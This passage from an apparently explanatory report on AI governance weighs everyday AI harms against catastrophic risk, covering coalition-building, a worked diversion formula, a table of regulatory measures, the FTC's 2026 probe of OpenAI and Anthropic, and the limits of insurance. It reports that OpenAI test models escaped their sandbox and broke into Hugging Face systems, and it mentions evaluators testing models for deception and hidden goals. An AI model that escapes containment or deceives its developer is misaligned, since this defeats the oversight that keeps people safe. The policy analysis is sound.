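Stix and Maas support this with three older cases. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a bitter public dispute in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It is believable that unity helps researchers influence how a technology is governed, but three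 chosen cases can't show how often it does, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to limit an expensive arms race.

Their remedy is the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same measure for different reasons without resolving their underlying disagreement. It suits urgent problems when that disagreement can't be settled soon. For example, someone worried about stolen card numbers and someone worried about AI-run attacks on power grids can both vote for a law that makes software companies fix security faults quickly.

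A coalition between people concerned about present harms and people concerned about catastrophic risk will tend to choose the measures that are easiest to agree on, which may not be the ones that lower catastrophic risk most. If its members spend three years on a law about labelling deepfakes and then stop working together, the law may be good, but the members worried about an AI takeover will have gained very little from supporting it.

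Present harms may nevertheless be the better way to get the public involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a campaign about teenagers and chatbots could win support for a regulator that later inspects the most capable models, but it could also produce one with power only over teenagers' chatbots.

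Warnings about catastrophe can also take political support away from action on present harms, and some suggest this happens through technology companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract from today's problems, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent. It also doubts that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, because a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then increased concern about existential risk. The paper does expect some distraction when a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down current harms. Warnings based on what current models do in tests, like those in section 7, are less open to this objection.

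### How much diversion it takes

An invented budget shows how much diversion would outweigh the benefits. Suppose that spending the whole budget directly on catastrophic risk lowers that risk by 0.4 percentage points. Spending it on everyday harms lowers the risk by 0.1 points as a side effect. If a share $d$ of the money would otherwise have gone to the direct work, choosing everyday harms lowers catastrophic risk by

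$$0.1 - 0.4d \text{ percentage points.}$$

This is zero when $d$ is 25 per cent. Above that, the work on everyday harms makes a catastrophe more likely than if nobody had moved the money.

| Share diverted from direct work | Change in catastrophic risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 |
| 10% | −0.06 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.10 |
| 100% | +0.30 |

The share depends on what the funder would have done otherwise, so the same project can divert a lot of effort under one funder and none under another. A consumer protection agency that goes after voice-cloning scams would not otherwise have spent the money on controlling superintelligent systems, so its $d$ is close to zero. If an AI company moves five engineers from research on deception to making its chatbot less flattering, $d$ is close to 100 per cent.

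The 25 per cent also depends on the two invented effects, because the break-even share is the side benefit divided by the direct benefit, here 0.1 divided by 0.4. If fixing the everyday harm does almost nothing about a catastrophe, with a side benefit of only 0.02 points, the break-even share falls to 5 per cent. This is the more realistic case for deepfakes or copyright disputes. If the best ideas for direct work have already been used and more money would lower the risk by only 0.2 points, the break-even share for the original side benefit rises to 50 per cent. If fixing the visible harm encourages people to rely on a system they should still be checking, the work may increase catastrophic risk even if no money is diverted.

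Nobody knows these effects well enough to put real numbers in the formula, but it can still help identify what two people disagree about. One may think direct work on controlling advanced AI currently achieves very little. The other may agree and also think the money comes from a different donor anyway.

Everyday harms also matter in themselves. If $d$ is 30 per cent, the choice raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, this adds 2,000 deaths on average. If the project also spares a million people from losing their savings, some people could reasonably think it worthwhile, though many would not. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same increase adds 1.6 million deaths on average, before counting anyone who would have been born later. Much of the disagreement about diversion is probably about how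 large and how likely the catastrophe is.

### Measures compared by their effect on each risk

Some measures avoid the problem by helping against both kinds of harm. The table compares seven. Its ratings are judgements about how each measure works, based on sections 6 to 8. The last column lists the people whose time each measure takes.

| Measure | Effect on everyday harms | Effect on catastrophic risk | Whose time it takes |
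|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident reporting | Moderate, if officials act on the reports | Low to moderate | Company compliance staff, regulators |
| California incident reporting | Low, since it covers only the most serious incidents | Moderate | Staff at a few leading developers |
| Liability | Moderate to high where victims can prove the cause | Low for losses larger than the company can pay | Lawyers and courts |
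| Independent evaluators | Depends on what they test | Moderate to high, if they can delay a release | Specialists in testing AI |
| Security patching | High for break-ins, low for scams that only trick people | Moderate | Software engineers |
| Bias audits | High for the system audited | Very low | Statisticians and employment lawyers |
| Consumer law | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Agency lawyers and company staff |

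Security patching is the work most likely to reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk (section 7). Bias audits are the least likely to do both, but they also divert little effort, because few of the people who can check whether a hiring tool is fair can also tell whether a model has hidden goals.

Work on present harms is most likely to divert effort from catastrophic risk among independent evaluators, because few people can test the most capable systems. An outside team that tests models before release might look for bad medical advice or for a willingness to deceive the developer, and time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Poor test results can stop a release. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did badly in safety testing. But the company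 made that decision itself, and evaluators without the power to delay a release depend on the developer to do so.

Of the two reporting laws in section 6, California's would miss most fraud, while the European one covers more but may keep its reports from the public. A report under either law lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, which covers everyday harms such as hidden charges and false advertising. In a 2026 investigation, it is trying to apply that law to more worrying incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency began investigating in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations.

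*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC issued 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The incidents in the news at the time looked little like ordinary consumer complaints. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed this, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. A public interest law group later sued OpenAI over the break-in, calling the company's conduct an unfair business practice, a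 legal category that also covers misleading subscriptions.

Consumer law could reduce catastrophic risk by forcing companies to hand over documents they would rather keep private, including records of near misses. It can also punish a company that advertises its models as safe when its own tests show otherwise. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

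Consumer law also fits catastrophic risk badly in other ways. A company accused of deceptive advertising can change the advertisement and leave the model as it is. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it has caused or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and a model that a company uses only internally has no consumers. Consumer law would be hardest to apply to the takeover described in Section 8, which begins inside a company.

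Work on present harms may also divert some effort inside the companies. The people who understand a safety incident well enough to answer 50 pages of questions about it are probably the people who would otherwise be working to prevent the next one. The diversion might be worthwhile if the answers lead to better safeguards, but as of late October the FTC had announced no findings.

The investigation does show that someone who distrusts catastrophe warnings can support a measure. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is investigating AI companies' safety even though he has accused them of trying to panic Americans so that policymakers will build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, although Ferguson might not support a measure that made sense only as protection against an AI takeover.

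Political attention can also do very little about either kind of risk. The day before news of the investigation came out, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves. Walker notes that the pledge's rules were similar to what the companies were already doing.

### Insurance and losses that nobody survives

Disaster finance has a rule for dividing money between frequent and rare losses. According to PreventionWeb, governments should usually reduce their frequent losses and pay for what remains, because that costs less than insuring them. For more catastrophic losses, insurance is normally cheaper than prevention, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, a government can pass the risk to investors or bear it.

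A hypothetical town floods every other year and loses $2 million each time, so its average loss is $1 million a year. An insurer would have to charge more than that to cover its own costs, perhaps $1.3 million a year. On average, the town would pay $300,000 a year more than it got back, in exchange for receiving money when it flooded. Drains that cost $200,000 a year and halve the damage would reduce its average loss by $500,000 a year.

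The town also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of an earthquake that does $500 million of damage. The average loss is again $1 million a year, but the town could never cover that damage by itself. Strengthening every building might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so insurance at $1.5 million a year is a much better option.

The rule is about financial losses. Insurance pays to rebuild the town's houses after the earthquake, but it doesn't stop them from falling on the people inside. PreventionWeb itself calls insurance only part of the solution and says governments also need to reduce a considerable share of their average annual loss.

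Applying the rule to AI without much thought would mean putting all prevention into everyday harms and leaving catastrophes to insurers. Relying on insurance might work for some medium-sized losses. An insurer can cover a company against an attack that shuts down its computers, and can refuse to cover companies that don't install security updates.

Insurance depends on most customers being unharmed in any given year. If 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous attack each year, and the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and charge accordingly. If instead an AI agent could exploit the same fault everywhere, with a 1 per cent chance each year of hitting all 1,000 companies at once, the average would still be 10 claims a year. But there would be no claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 companies would claim from a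 fund that could pay only 10 of them.

Passing the risk to investors raises the limit. With a catastrophe bond, for example, investors lend money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. They still have to be solvent when the disaster happens, so the bond is of little use if it also destroys the financial system.

Prevention is the only workable option for human extinction. Insurers and governments could not cover the loss, and courts could not impose fines or award damages afterwards, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A government could still charge developers in advance for the risk they create, which would give them a reason to reduce it, and spend the money on prevention.
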